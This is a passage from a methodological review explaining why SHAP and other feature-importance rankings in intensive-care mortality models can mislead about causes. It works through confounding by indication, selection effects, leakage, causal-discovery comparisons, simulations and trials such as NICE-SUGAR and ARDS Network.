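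3. Redraw the training patients at random with replacement, then tune and train every model again with a new seed. Repeat this many times, for example 200.
4. For each predictor, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks.
5. Group predictors that carry similar information, and repeat the ranking with each group as a single entry.

Models can rank predictors differently because SHAP software may return log-odds for one model and probabilities for another. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) dealt with this by converting each predictor's importance to a share of its model's total. This makes the sizes comparable, but the two scales still weight changes in low-risk and medium-risk patients differently, so it is safer to use one scale for every model.

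Many published rankings would look different if they gave each predictor a range of ranks. In an invented example, age ranks 1st or 2nd, urea between 2nd and 11th, and creatinine between 3rd and 14th. A paper that reported only one model's ranking might place urea 2nd and creatinine 12th, suggesting a difference that the data do not support. Refitting one type of model does not always show the full range, because other types may fit equally well. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) therefore collects models of several types that perform almost equally well and plots every predictor's importance in each. The Rashomon Importance Distribution, which *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) describes, accounts for both the variation among such models and changes in the data.

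Caraker and colleagues suggest testing a pair of predictors by training M models, taking the difference between the two predictors' importance in each, and dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences over √M. They treat the ranking as unstable if the result is below 1.96. If the average difference is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05, 25 models give 0.02/(0.05/√25) = 2.0, which just passes. This supports the average ranking, but if the differences follow a normal distribution, about 34% of single models would still reverse the order.

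To form groups, Caraker and colleagues start with predictors whose correlation is above 0.5 in either direction. An analyst can then add up each patient's SHAP values within a group, keeping the plus and minus signs, and average the absolute totals across patients. In the invented kidney example, the three measurements together rank first in every model. Caraker and colleagues suggest describing the members of an unstable group as "interchangeable contributors", but in medicine they can be interchangeable only for prediction, not for treatment.

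### What agreement can rule out

If a predictor stays near the top across boosted trees, logistic regression and hundreds of refits, its rank is unlikely to be due to the random seed, the structure of the trees or a few mislabelled patients. When its rank varies widely among equally accurate models, a model can predict accurately without relying heavily on it. The predictor may still be a cause, because other variables can contain the same information.

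Agreement between models does not rule out confounding, because they all learn from the same records. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, insulin prescription was a proxy for a missing diabetes diagnosis. Any accurate model trained on those data would probably use the prescription, whatever its loss function or tree shape. Data from more patients would make the prescription's rank more certain but would not show that insulin causes harm.

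Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, show that a predictor can look important in every good model because other variables are missing from the data. They predicted loan defaults and calculated each predictor's range of importance across all near-optimal models. When the share of a borrower's accounts with an unpaid balance was the only predictor, its range was clearly above zero. Once they added other known predictors, the range included zero.

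The method widens the range of importance values for a predictor to allow for unmeasured variables, but the analyst has to judge how much those variables could matter. The range still describes how important the predictor would be in a fuller prediction model, not how changing it would affect the outcome.

Using a second database helps only if its sources of bias differ from those in the first. Gao and colleagues' three strongest predictors were haemoglobin, a previous heart attack and creatinine. They used raised creatinine as one of the criteria for deterioration, so its high rank partly results from that definition. A previous heart attack lowered the predicted risk. They suggest this may reflect how hospitals treat such patients or which ones enter intensive care. If hospitals in both databases follow similar practices, models trained on each could agree almost perfectly and still make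 a previous heart attack look protective.

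## How intensive care data make non-causes predictive

Gao and colleagues suggested that hospital practice might explain why a previous heart attack looked protective in their models. Such patterns are common in intensive care records because doctors decide whom to admit, which tests to order and which treatments to give based largely on how ill a patient seems. These decisions can help a model predict death even if they did not cause it.

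### Treatments given to the sickest patients

In an invented example, a drug reduces the risk of death by a fifth. Doctors give it to most of the severely ill patients and to few of the others:

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 240 | 96 | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Mild, untreated | 600 | 30 | 5% |
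| All treated | 340 | 100 | 29% |
| All untreated | 660 | 60 | 9% |

Treated patients die three times as often as untreated ones, although the drug helps both severely ill and less ill patients. This happens because sicker patients are more likely to be treated, which makes treatment a sign of severe illness. The problem is called confounding by indication. Here, 71% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 9% of untreated ones.

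If the records don't include severity, a model can learn only the last two rows. Being treated then raises a patient's predicted risk from the overall 16% to 29%, a SHAP value of +13 percentage points. The prediction is accurate, but a hospital that stopped using the drug because of it would have 185 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 160.

If the records do include severity, the model can learn the first four rows. Using the version of SHAP that breaks the correlation between predictors, severity then has an average absolute value of 17 points and the drug only 2. The drug now ranks low, although treating everyone instead of no one would prevent 37 deaths per 1,000.

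Whether the drug looks protective or harmful can also depend on the SHAP settings. For a severely ill patient who received it, the drug gets −4 points if SHAP breaks the correlation between the drug and severity, so it looks protective. It gets +6 points if SHAP keeps the correlation, because the formula then also counts receiving the drug as evidence of severity when severity is still unknown.

Real records usually measure severity imperfectly. Suppose a bedside score flags 80% of the severely ill patients and 10% of the others, regardless of treatment. Among flagged patients, 38% of the treated and 25% of the untreated die. Among unflagged patients, 17% of the treated and 6% of the untreated die. A model that included this score would still associate the drug with death in both groups.

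Something similar probably happened in a CatBoost model of COVID-19. Yu, Halalau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning methods to predict mechanical ventilation and mortality*, studied 3,491 patients admitted to eight Michigan hospitals early in the pandemic, 506 of whom died. Mechanical ventilation was the strongest predictor of death, and admission to intensive care and drugs that raise blood pressure also ranked high. Doctors use all three when a patient is deteriorating.

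The treatments were the model's main signs of how ill patients later became, because its vital signs came from the emergency department and its 34 predictors included no blood tests. Ventilation can also injure the lungs, and Yu and colleagues suggest that fear, scarce resources and limited knowledge of the disease may have increased the use of ventilation, the number of deaths, or both. The ranking cannot show how much of the association came from harm and how much from the illness that made ventilation necessary.

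Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is if doctors withhold it from the patients most likely to have the outcome. In *A machine learning model for robust prediction of sepsis-induced coagulopathy*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used data from 15,479 MIMIC-IV patients to predict a clotting disorder that doctors diagnose partly from low platelet counts and slow clotting. Heparin, a drug that prevents clots, mostly had negative SHAP values in their gradient-boosting model. The researchers took this to suggest that heparin "may reduce the risk" of the disorder, although their abstract lists it among the risk factors.

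Doctors often avoid heparin when a patient's blood already clots poorly, because it can cause bleeding. On the first day of sepsis, the median clotting time was 17.25 seconds in patients with the disorder and 12.6 seconds in the others. If doctors withheld heparin because of such results, patients who received it would have the disorder less often even if the drug did nothing to prevent it. The team also cites a study linking early heparin to lower mortality, but that study used MIMIC-IV too and could have the same problem.

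### Asthma and pneumonia

Treatment can make a dangerous condition look protective. For example, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the 1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of death.

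According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. In an invented example of how this could happen, 20% of patients with asthma and 12% of the others would die without intensive care. Intensive care reduces the risk of death by 60% for both groups, and hospitals give it to 90% of patients with asthma but only 20% of the others. As a result, 9.2% of patients with asthma die, compared with 10.6% of the others.

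The prediction is correct as long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients this way. If a hospital used the prediction to send these patients home, they would lose the care that made it correct.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the same pattern, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it. They could not tell what other patterns of this kind the neural networks might contain.

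Caruana and colleagues later analysed 14,199 patients from the project with a model that let them plot each predictor's effect separately. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that patients with these conditions also received earlier or more intensive care.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper gives no figures on the care these patients received, and none of the model's 46 predictors was a treatment. Caruana (2017) adds, in slides from a talk, that people with asthma often seek care sooner, which could also lower their death rate whether or not they went to intensive care.

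### Mediators and early signs

When an earlier cause acts through a mediator, a model can attribute the cause's effect to the mediator, as happened with smoking and hypertension in Carriero and colleagues' simulation. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have heart disease. Blood pressure falls dangerously in 40% of them and in 10% of the other 800. Half of the patients with low blood pressure die, as do 5% of the rest, whether or not they have heart disease. The death rate is therefore 23% with heart disease and 9.5% without it. Once a tree has split on blood pressure, however, a further split on heart disease does not improve its predictions. A model that used only information from before the fall in blood pressure would rank heart disease much higher.

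Koebe, Saibel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards actionable hypotension prediction*, used an XGBoost model and MIMIC-III data to predict whether doctors would start a drug to support the patient's circulation within the next 15 minutes. The lowest blood pressure in the previous two hours ranked first in feature importance, and chronic illnesses contributed little to the predictions. Yet patients had heart disease in 41% of the stays in which doctors started such a drug, compared with 28% of the others. Heart disease may have contributed to many of the falls in blood pressure, but the model could use the blood pressure readings directly.

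Low blood pressure was also an early sign of the outcome, because doctors start these drugs largely in response to it. Its top rank therefore partly reflects how doctors prescribe. Sedatives also ranked high. Patients received them in 80% of the stays with circulation drugs and 36% of those without. Sedatives can lower blood pressure by widening blood vessels, but sicker patients also tend to need more sedation. Koebe and colleagues interpret such treatments mainly as signs of deterioration.

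Some early signs are by-products of the process that leads to the outcome. Bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears from the blood, was the leading predictor in the model of clotting disorders. A failing liver lets bilirubin build up and makes fewer clotting factors, so bilirubin can predict clotting disorders without causing them, like C-reactive protein in the earlier causal graph.

Variation in the size of red blood cells ranked second, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues suggest that high values "may promote" the disorder. They recommend managing this variation, along with bilirubin and the other leading predictors, to prevent clotting problems. The SHAP values cannot justify treating these signs of illness as a way to prevent clotting problems.

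### The decision to order a test

A test can predict death even if the result is normal, because doctors order more tests when they are worried. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined this in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, simply having had the test was associated with whether the patient was alive about three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race.

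They then compared the test results with the tests' timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test). The result, the timing or both improved predictions for 174 tests, and for 118 of these, timing predicted survival better than the result did. Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Moving a blood test to the afternoon would not plausibly save lives. Patients tested at 4 am were more likely to be staying in hospital, which explained some but not all of the difference.

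But for 22 tests, including cholesterol measurements, patients who had the test were more likely to survive, probably because doctors order these tests at routine check-ups.

Most of these patients were not in intensive care, where the hour of a blood test may reveal less because staff routinely take blood early in the morning. But staff still test sicker intensive care patients more often. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose levels that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work found that at least part of the rhythm came from this difference in testing.

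Testing patterns can affect a model even if it has no predictor for the time or number of tests. Many models, including those of Zhao and colleagues, use the worst value from the first day, and more measurements give more chances of an extreme one. Suppose two patients have the same average heart rate, 90 beats per minute, and their readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 8. The highest of four readings will average about 98, and the highest of 24 about 106. If nurses take 24 readings from the patient who worries them more and four from the other, the difference in the model's heart-rate predictor will reflect some of their concern.

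A missing result can also reflect a doctor's judgment. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, a urea value of zero meant that staff had not measured urea or had assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients, probably because doctors had seen no reason to order the test.

### Who reaches intensive care

The earlier causal graph showed that surgery can look protective among intensive care patients even if it has no effect. The distortion can be large. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 10% have a severe infection and 10% have had major surgery, and neither makes the other more likely. Of the patients with an infection, 20% die, compared with 2% of the others. Surgery has no effect on survival, so the death rate is 3.8% with or without it.

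The hospital admits everyone with an infection or recent surgery to intensive care. The unit therefore receives 1,000 surgical patients, 100 of them infected, and 900 infected patients who had no surgery. In the intensive care records, 3.8% of surgical patients die, compared with 20% of the rest. Surgery appears to prevent four-fifths of deaths, and any accurate model without information about infection would use surgery as a predictor. Stenwig and colleagues' AdaBoost model ranked elective surgery fifth, and this kind of selection could be part of the reason.

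Selection can also distort the role of age. Yu and colleagues discuss a New York study of COVID-19 in which patients over 65 were less likely to go to intensive care despite their high mortality. If doctors kept the frailest older patients on ordinary wards, the older patients in an intensive care database would be unusually fit. A model trained on that database would underestimate the risk associated with old age among all hospital patients.

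Researchers further select their sample when they exclude patients with incomplete records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those with severe, life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, so a study that required many results would favour sicker patients. The direction of any bias is harder to guess in intensive care studies that drop incomplete records, such as that of Zhao and colleagues, because a record may also be incomplete if the patient died soon after arrival.

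### Information recorded too late

Some predictors contain information from after the model is supposed to make its prediction. This problem, known as leakage, can make a predictor rank high because it partly records the outcome. Yu and colleagues' COVID-19 model included the total length of the hospital stay and the number of days on steroids and anticoagulants. Length of stay was among the main predictors of death, but death ends a hospital stay, so the outcome helps determine this predictor. Yu and colleagues discuss using the model for daily risk assessments, although the total length of a stay isn't known until it ends.

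Diagnosis codes cause a less obvious form of leakage. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* that many models predict death in hospital from codes that staff finalise only after the patient has left or died. A code for cardiac arrest, for example, may describe the death itself. According to ACDIS's *Use of diagnostic codes in AI prediction models can inflate performance levels*, the study used MIMIC-IV records of 180,640 intensive care and emergency patients and found that such codes can make models look more accurate than they would be in use.

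Codes for long-standing conditions such as diabetes are less likely to reveal the outcome, but a model used at the bedside would need to get that information from another source. Researchers can detect much of this leakage by checking when each value first became available. Leakage raises AUROC, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a model is free of it.

### Ward transfers and readmission

Several of these problems can affect the same ranking. In *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment*, Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026) used 20,000 MIMIC-III stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care within 30 days. Their main analysis used neural networks, but the same problems would arise with boosted trees trained on these records. The number of ward transfers before intensive care ranked first among 17 background predictors. Readmitted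 patients had averaged 4.4 transfers, compared with 0.9 for the others.

The researchers interpret this as evidence that disrupted care and pressure on beds put patients at risk. Repeated moves may well do harm, for instance if staff lose information at each handover. But patients with long, complicated illnesses also move between wards more often. When the researchers removed transfers and emergency department waiting time from one model, its AUROC went from 0.825 to 0.826, so it ranked patients just as well without either predictor.

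They measured bed pressure by subtracting each patient's stay from the unit's average, so a positive number meant an early departure. They write that early departure was associated with more readmissions, and that this "refutes indication confounding". In their summary of the data, however, readmitted patients had stayed 18 hours longer than the unit average, and the others 2 hours less. The relationship could reverse after accounting for other predictors, but even a reversal would not rule out confounding. The importance score they cite as support is a share of the total, so it doesn't show whether early departure was associated with more or fewer readmissions.

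The model is meant to help doctors decide when a patient can leave intensive care, but hospitals normally finalise the primary diagnosis code and the billing category, which ranked second and fourth, after discharge. Newborns made up a fifth of the stays, and only 3.6% of them were readmitted, compared with 11.6% of other patients. Newborns have had little time to move between wards, so the number of transfers may partly distinguish them from adults.

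The team also counted patients who died in hospital as not readmitted. A condition that kills patients before they can return to intensive care could therefore appear to protect them from readmission.

### Causes that hardly vary

Importance scores tend to rank rare conditions low, however deadly they are, and the same happens to a cause that nearly every patient shares. For a yes-or-no predictor at the first split of a tree, the decrease in Gini impurity is

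2 × s × (1 − s) × d²,

where s is the share of patients with the predictor and d is the difference in death rates between those with and without it. The middle part, s × (1 − s), is largest when half of the patients have the predictor and approaches zero when almost everyone does. The average absolute SHAP value in a model with only this predictor contains the same part: it is 2 × s × (1 − s) times the absolute size of d.

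Suppose a treatment cuts the risk of death from 40% to 20%, and doctors assign it at random. If half of the patients receive it, the impurity decrease is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. If 98% receive it, the decrease is 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0016. The treatment is equally effective in both cases, but its importance is about one-thirteenth as large when almost everyone gets it.

In Koebe and colleagues' data, patients received crystalloids, the basic intravenous fluids, in all stays with circulation drugs and 95% of the others. Fluids often restore blood pressure, but whether a patient ever received them hardly distinguishes the two groups. In the study of clotting disorders, every patient had a known or suspected infection, so infection could not appear in the ranking even though it triggers sepsis.

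By contrast, the invented drug from the start of this section has an impurity decrease of 0.019 when severity is missing from the records. That is about 12 times the score of the treatment that halves deaths and reaches 98% of patients, and it comes from an association in the wrong direction.

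## How rankings compare with causal evidence

Individual examples can show that a variable ranks high without causing death, or that a cause ranks low, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers need to compare a ranking with a list of causes obtained in another way. Some have inferred such a list from the same patient records, and others have simulated data with causes they chose. Randomised trials give better evidence about real patients, though usually for one treatment at a time.

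### Importance and supposed causes in heart failure

*Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (Hou, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) compares the importance scores of gradient-boosted trees with causal graphs that algorithms inferred from the same data. The data were the records of 7,333 men in All of Us, a US research programme, of whom 4,799 had heart failure and 2,534 had no cardiovascular disease. The 33 variables were age, height, weight, vital signs and blood tests.

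The team used two causal discovery methods, which draw arrows from inferred causes to their effects and give each arrow a strength. DirectLiNGAM assumes straight-line relationships. If x causes y and the random variation does not follow a normal distribution, the part of y that x does not explain is unrelated to x, whereas the part of x that y does not explain is still related to y. The method uses this difference to choose the direction of each arrow. NOTEARS-MLP also allows curved relationships. It trains a small neural network to predict each variable from the others, and penalises graphs whose arrows form a loop.

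Each method produced one group of supposed causes of heart failure and another of supposed effects. Hou and colleagues ranked the variables within each group by the strength of their arrows and by their importance in the boosted trees. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Method | Supposed causes | Correlation with importance | Supposed effects | Correlation with importance |
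|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS-MLP | 12 | 0.89 | 11 | 0.90 |
| DirectLiNGAM | 9 | 0.63 (not significant) | 17 | 0.73 |

With NOTEARS-MLP, importance tracked causal strength as closely for supposed effects of the outcome as for its supposed causes. Hou and colleagues conclude that importance can serve as a proxy for causal strength but does not distinguish causes from effects.

The correlations alone do not prove the second part of that conclusion, because the team ranked each group separately. The correlations could have been the same even if all 12 causes had ranked above all 11 effects. But the published ranks show that the groups were mixed. Age, which NOTEARS-MLP labelled a cause, ranked above haemoglobin and urea, which it labelled effects. Both of those ranked above variation in red blood cell size, which it labelled a cause.

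The lower figure for DirectLiNGAM's causes is limited evidence of a mismatch. With only nine variables, a correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant. More than half of the mismatch comes from triglycerides, a type of blood fat, which ranked fourth by importance and ninth by causal strength. Each variable's simple correlation with heart failure matched DirectLiNGAM's ranking better (0.90) than boosted-tree importance did.

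### How far to trust the heart failure study

The two methods often disagree about which variables are causes. Of the 22 variables that both linked to heart failure, they gave 13 the same label and 9 opposite labels. If they had assigned labels independently, in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 11.

The two methods disagree most clearly about age. In the NOTEARS-MLP graph, age is the strongest cause of heart failure, whereas in the DirectLiNGAM graph it is the strongest effect, which is impossible because an illness cannot change a person's age. Hou and colleagues prefer NOTEARS-MLP partly for this reason, but a correct arrow for age does not show that the method's other arrows are correct. Creatinine is the strongest cause of heart failure in the DirectLiNGAM graph but an effect in the NOTEARS-MLP graph. Both could be right, since kidney disease can damage the heart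 and a failing heart can damage the kidneys, but neither method allows arrows in both directions.

Hou and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no diagnosis of heart failure with a neural network's score, because both methods need an outcome that can take many values. They trained the network to predict heart failure from the 33 variables and stopped when it was right for 90% of patients. This is a problem because a score calculated from the variables cannot also cause them, yet NOTEARS-MLP labelled 11 of them as its effects.

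The substitution also makes agreement with the boosted trees less surprising. The neural network and the trees learned to predict the same diagnoses from the same variables, so both would tend to rely on the most informative variables. This may partly explain a high correlation between importance and causal strength.

The team then dropped the patients whom the network had misclassified, which can make associations look much stronger. Suppose 80% of older men and 20% of younger men have heart failure, and a model predicts it for every older man and no younger man. Once the analyst removes the model's mistakes, every remaining older man has heart failure and no remaining younger man does, so age appears to determine the diagnosis completely.

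The 33 variables also leave out likely confounders, including smoking. Both methods labelled HDL cholesterol as a cause, but smoking lowers HDL and raises the risk of heart failure, so it could make low HDL look like a cause even if low HDL were harmless.

Even without these problems, the study would be only indirect evidence about ICU risk models, because the men were not intensive care patients and the outcome was a diagnosis rather than death. The figure of 0.89 shows that two analyses of the same records agreed, but this agreement doesn't establish that the boosted trees had found real causes.

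A comparison outside medicine found weaker agreement. In *From Predictive Importance to Causality*, Arshad, Kandanur and colleagues (2024) trained CatBoost and LightGBM to predict house prices in Ames, Iowa, using 2,930 sales. They also estimated how much changing each feature would change the price. The correlation between the SHAP ranking and the ranking by estimated effect was 0.48.

The effects in that study were also estimates, and the team measured them per unit of each feature. One year of a house's age is a small unit compared with having a fireplace or not. SHAP importance instead reflects how much each feature varies among the houses, so the two rankings could differ even if both methods had worked perfectly.

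### Simulations that rankings pass

Rankings can reflect causal effects accurately when a simulation's equations are simple. In *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) first simulated eight independent causes with equal effects. A random forest's built-in importance scores were about equal across the eight causes, and so were its SHAP values.

In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) ran a larger test with XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and two newer kinds of model. They simulated 48 settings 50 times each, with 200 or 1,000 cases and 10 or 50 predictors. Some predictors entered the equation for the outcome, others were only correlated with one that did (up to 0.9), and the rest were noise.

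In one of their methods, they retrained each model without one predictor at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. If the equation contained k predictors, they took the k whose removal reduced accuracy most and counted how many were in the equation. On average, 94–99% were in it when the effects were linear or began at a threshold, compared with 79–83% when predictors mattered only in combination.

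These results are encouraging, but the test favoured the method. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen gave it the number of predictors to select, and the data contained no hidden confounders and no variables affected by the outcome. They also did not test the built-in scores and TreeSHAP values that clinical papers usually report. Retraining has an advantage over both when the true predictor is in the data, because a predictor that is only correlated with it adds nothing further and its correct score is therefore zero.

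SHAP-type scores can give credit to a predictor that is only correlated with the causes of an outcome, even when the scores contain no estimation error. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) simulated 200 predictors, including three that directly affected the outcome and four that were only correlated with those three. The exact Shapley scores, which the researchers calculated from the equations, were 0.19, 0.29 and 0.23 for the three direct predictors and 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 for the other four. Better estimation would not remove this credit, because the correlated predictors carry information about the outcome.

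Scoring each predictor alone does not solve the problem either. Martin and Haufe note that it would correctly give breakfast no importance in their diabetes example. But in the settings where Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's predictors mattered only in combination, the correct score for each predictor alone was zero, even for those in the equation.

*Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested XGBoost on simulated share returns, loan defaults and fraud. Gain scores, which researchers commonly use, ranked the true causes highest every time, and SHAP values, also common, did so in 98% of cases.

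This was an easy test because each dataset had two causes and only two or three other features, so random guessing would have been right 40–50% of the time. The study also used a single random seed. The fraud data included consequences of fraud, such as a locked account. In that data, the causes' average gain was only 3.9 times that of the other features, compared with 7.4 times for share returns.

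### Simulations that rankings fail

Strong correlation between variables makes it harder for a model to separate causes from variables that have no effect. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated a cause and a second variable that had no effect but was correlated with the cause at 0.9. Boosted trees attributed a small part of the cause's effect to the second variable, and random forests attributed more. The researchers measured the average slope of the predictions instead of SHAP values, so the size of the error may be different in published rankings.

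Handorf, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Variable selection in social-environmental data*, used 1,000 real census variables, which are correlated with one another much as laboratory results are. They simulated an outcome that depended on 10 of these variables and repeated this 500 times. Three kinds of tree ensemble, including random forests, identified the 10 less well than a regression that first grouped correlated variables. Five of the 10 had a near-copy among the other variables, with a correlation above 0.95. The team did not test boosted trees.

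Hidden confounders can distort rankings more. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated subscription renewals for 10,000 customers. They trained XGBoost on eight features but withheld two others, including how much each customer needed the product.

The top three features by SHAP were the customer's discount, advertising spending and the number of software faults the customer had reported. None was a reliable guide to keeping customers:

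- Discounts slightly increased renewals, but the model associated them with fewer, because sales staff gave larger discounts to customers who needed the product less.
- Advertising had no effect. It was correlated with recent upgrades and heavy use of the product, which did increase renewals.
- Reporting a fault had no effect. Customers who needed the product more reported more faults and also renewed more often.

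The model estimated the effect of the local economy well because the economy was unrelated to the other features and had no hidden confounder. Few variables in intensive care meet both conditions. The discount, whose effect the model also estimated in the wrong direction, is more like a treatment that doctors give mainly to the sickest patients.

A consequence of the outcome can push the real causes down the ranking. In a second simulation, with 10,000 cases, Vowels included a predictor equal to half the outcome's value plus a little noise. This consequence received nearly all the importance in both the random forest's built-in scores and the SHAP values, while the two direct causes scored very low. When Vowels removed the consequence and retrained the forest, one direct cause still ranked below the top two.

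That cause also had a misleading correlation with the outcome. Raising it would have raised the outcome, but the two were negatively correlated (−0.59) because another variable affected both. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) also included indirect correlations of this kind. Only 7 of the 81 features related to the outcome in that study were causes, and none of the methods tested, including SHAP on a random forest, reliably separated them from the rest.

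*Causal SHAP* compared several versions of SHAP with known effects in simulated data. A diet score affected cardiovascular risk indirectly, with a true value of 0.55. One standard version gave −0.55, another −0.19 and a third 1.31.

A model can predict outcomes more accurately while estimating causal effects less accurately. Pichler and Hartig simulated lung cancer, smoking, diet and lung volume, where lung volume was a collider. Models that included lung volume predicted cancer better in patients like those in the training data, but they distorted the estimated effect of smoking and predicted worse in a simulated trial. A researcher who chose the model with the higher AUROC on similar patients would therefore have chosen the worse one for deciding what to change.

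The simulations suggest that a ranking's success at identifying causes depends more on how the data arose than on which boosting program the researcher uses. Intensive care records contain hidden confounders, early signs of death and treatments chosen according to severity, so high success rates in simulations without these complications are probably too optimistic for ICU risk models. None of the simulations reproduces an intensive care unit closely enough to estimate how often a real ranking would be wrong.

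### Blood glucose: a strong predictor in trials

Blood glucose has one of the longest records among the predictors that doctors have tried to change in trials. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, the protocol for a review of the trials, notes that researchers had known for many years that critically ill patients with high glucose die more often. In a 2001 trial of 1,548 patients in one surgical intensive care unit, using insulin to keep glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dl reduced deaths. The treatment did not reduce deaths in a second trial at the same centre, with 1,200 medical patients. Many professional organisations recommended it, largely because of these two trials.

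The NICE-SUGAR trial, published in 2009, found the opposite in about 6,100 patients. It compared a tight glucose target of 81–108 mg/dl with a more moderate one, which *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* gives as 140–180 mg/dl. Within 90 days, 27.5% of patients with the tight target died, compared with 24.9% of those with the moderate target. Tight control also caused more episodes of dangerously low glucose. *Quantity Over Quality*, a review of hospital quality measures, reports that a 2011 analysis of several trials found no clear reduction in deaths, and that the American College of Physicians advised against intensive insulin treatment that year.

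NICE-SUGAR compared tight glucose control with moderate control, not with leaving patients at 300 mg/dl, so it does not show that high glucose is harmless. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* found that the moderate arm closely matched usual care at the time. Insulin can also lower glucose too far, so the harm from treatment may have exceeded any benefit of lower glucose.

### Kidney failure, albumin and haemoglobin

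Other trials have tested interventions aimed at variables that often appear in risk models. Urine output and urea, two signs of kidney function, ranked high in the models by Zhao and colleagues and by Stenwig and colleagues. Haemoglobin was one of the three strongest predictors in Gao and colleagues' models of deterioration. Albumin, a blood protein that tends to fall in severe illness, is an input to APACHE IV.

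STARRT-AKI (2020) tested whether starting dialysis early helps patients with acute kidney injury. ALBIOS (2014) gave albumin to patients with severe sepsis, and TRISS (2014) compared two haemoglobin levels at which doctors would transfuse patients in septic shock. In each trial, the more active treatment made little difference to deaths:

| Predictor | Trial | Treatments compared | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
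| Glucose | NICE-SUGAR | Tight or moderate control | 27.5% or 24.9% by 90 days |
| Kidney failure | STARRT-AKI | Early or standard start of dialysis | 43.9% or 43.7% by 90 days |
| Albumin | ALBIOS | Albumin with other fluids, or other fluids alone | 31.8% or 32.0% by 28 days |
| Haemoglobin | TRISS | Transfusion at 9 g/dl or at 7 g/dl | 45.0% or 43.0% by 90 days |

These trials were not designed to test importance rankings, so any conclusion about rankings is an inference. The results suggest that a strong predictor of death can be a poor target for treatment, but they do not prove that the predictors have no causal role, because each trial tested one way of changing a predictor. Dialysis takes over some of the kidneys' work but does not repair them, and many patients in the standard group of STARRT-AKI also received it later. A transfusion raises haemoglobin but does not treat the bleeding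 or illness that lowered it.

The trials could also have missed small effects. ALBIOS had about 900 patients in each arm, so chance alone could move the difference in death rates by about 4 percentage points in either direction. A real reduction of 2 points would have been hard to detect.

The four trials also cannot be used to estimate how often rankings identify causes. The predictors they tested were not a random sample of high-ranking ones, and large intensive care trials often find no difference in deaths, regardless of what first suggested the treatment.

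### Tidal volume: a proven cause with little to rank

Tidal volume, the amount of air a ventilator delivers with each breath, shows the opposite mismatch. In 2000, the ARDS Network published a trial that randomly assigned 861 patients with acute lung injury to breaths of 6 or 12 ml per kilogram of predicted body weight. Of the patients given the smaller breaths, 31.0% died, compared with 39.8% of those given the larger ones. Because the assignment was random, the difference is strong evidence that the ventilator strategy affected survival.

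A risk model can easily leave out tidal volume. APACHE IV includes whether a patient is on a ventilator, but not the tidal volume. Stenwig and colleagues chose inputs close to those of APACHE IV, and ventilation ranked second or third in all three of their models. A ranking like theirs can place ventilation near the top without including the setting that the trial showed doctors should change.

Tidal volume might not rank near the top even if it were added to the inputs, because it would hardly vary if every unit now used about 6 ml per kilogram. Even in the trial, where about half of the patients received each setting, a first split on tidal volume would lower Gini impurity by only 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.088² = 0.0039. The split on lactate in the earlier invented example of 100 patients lowered it by 0.061, about 16 times as much, although the example gave no evidence that lowering lactate would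 save anyone.

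## Adding causal assumptions to attribution, and estimating effects directly

Trials have tested only a few of the predictors that ICU risk models use. For the others, researchers have tried to get causal information from existing records. Some build causal assumptions into the importance scores, while others don't use the ranking and instead estimate the effect of one treatment at a time.

### Causal Shapley values

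SHAP values depend on v(S), the expected prediction when the model knows only the predictors in S. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define it as

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

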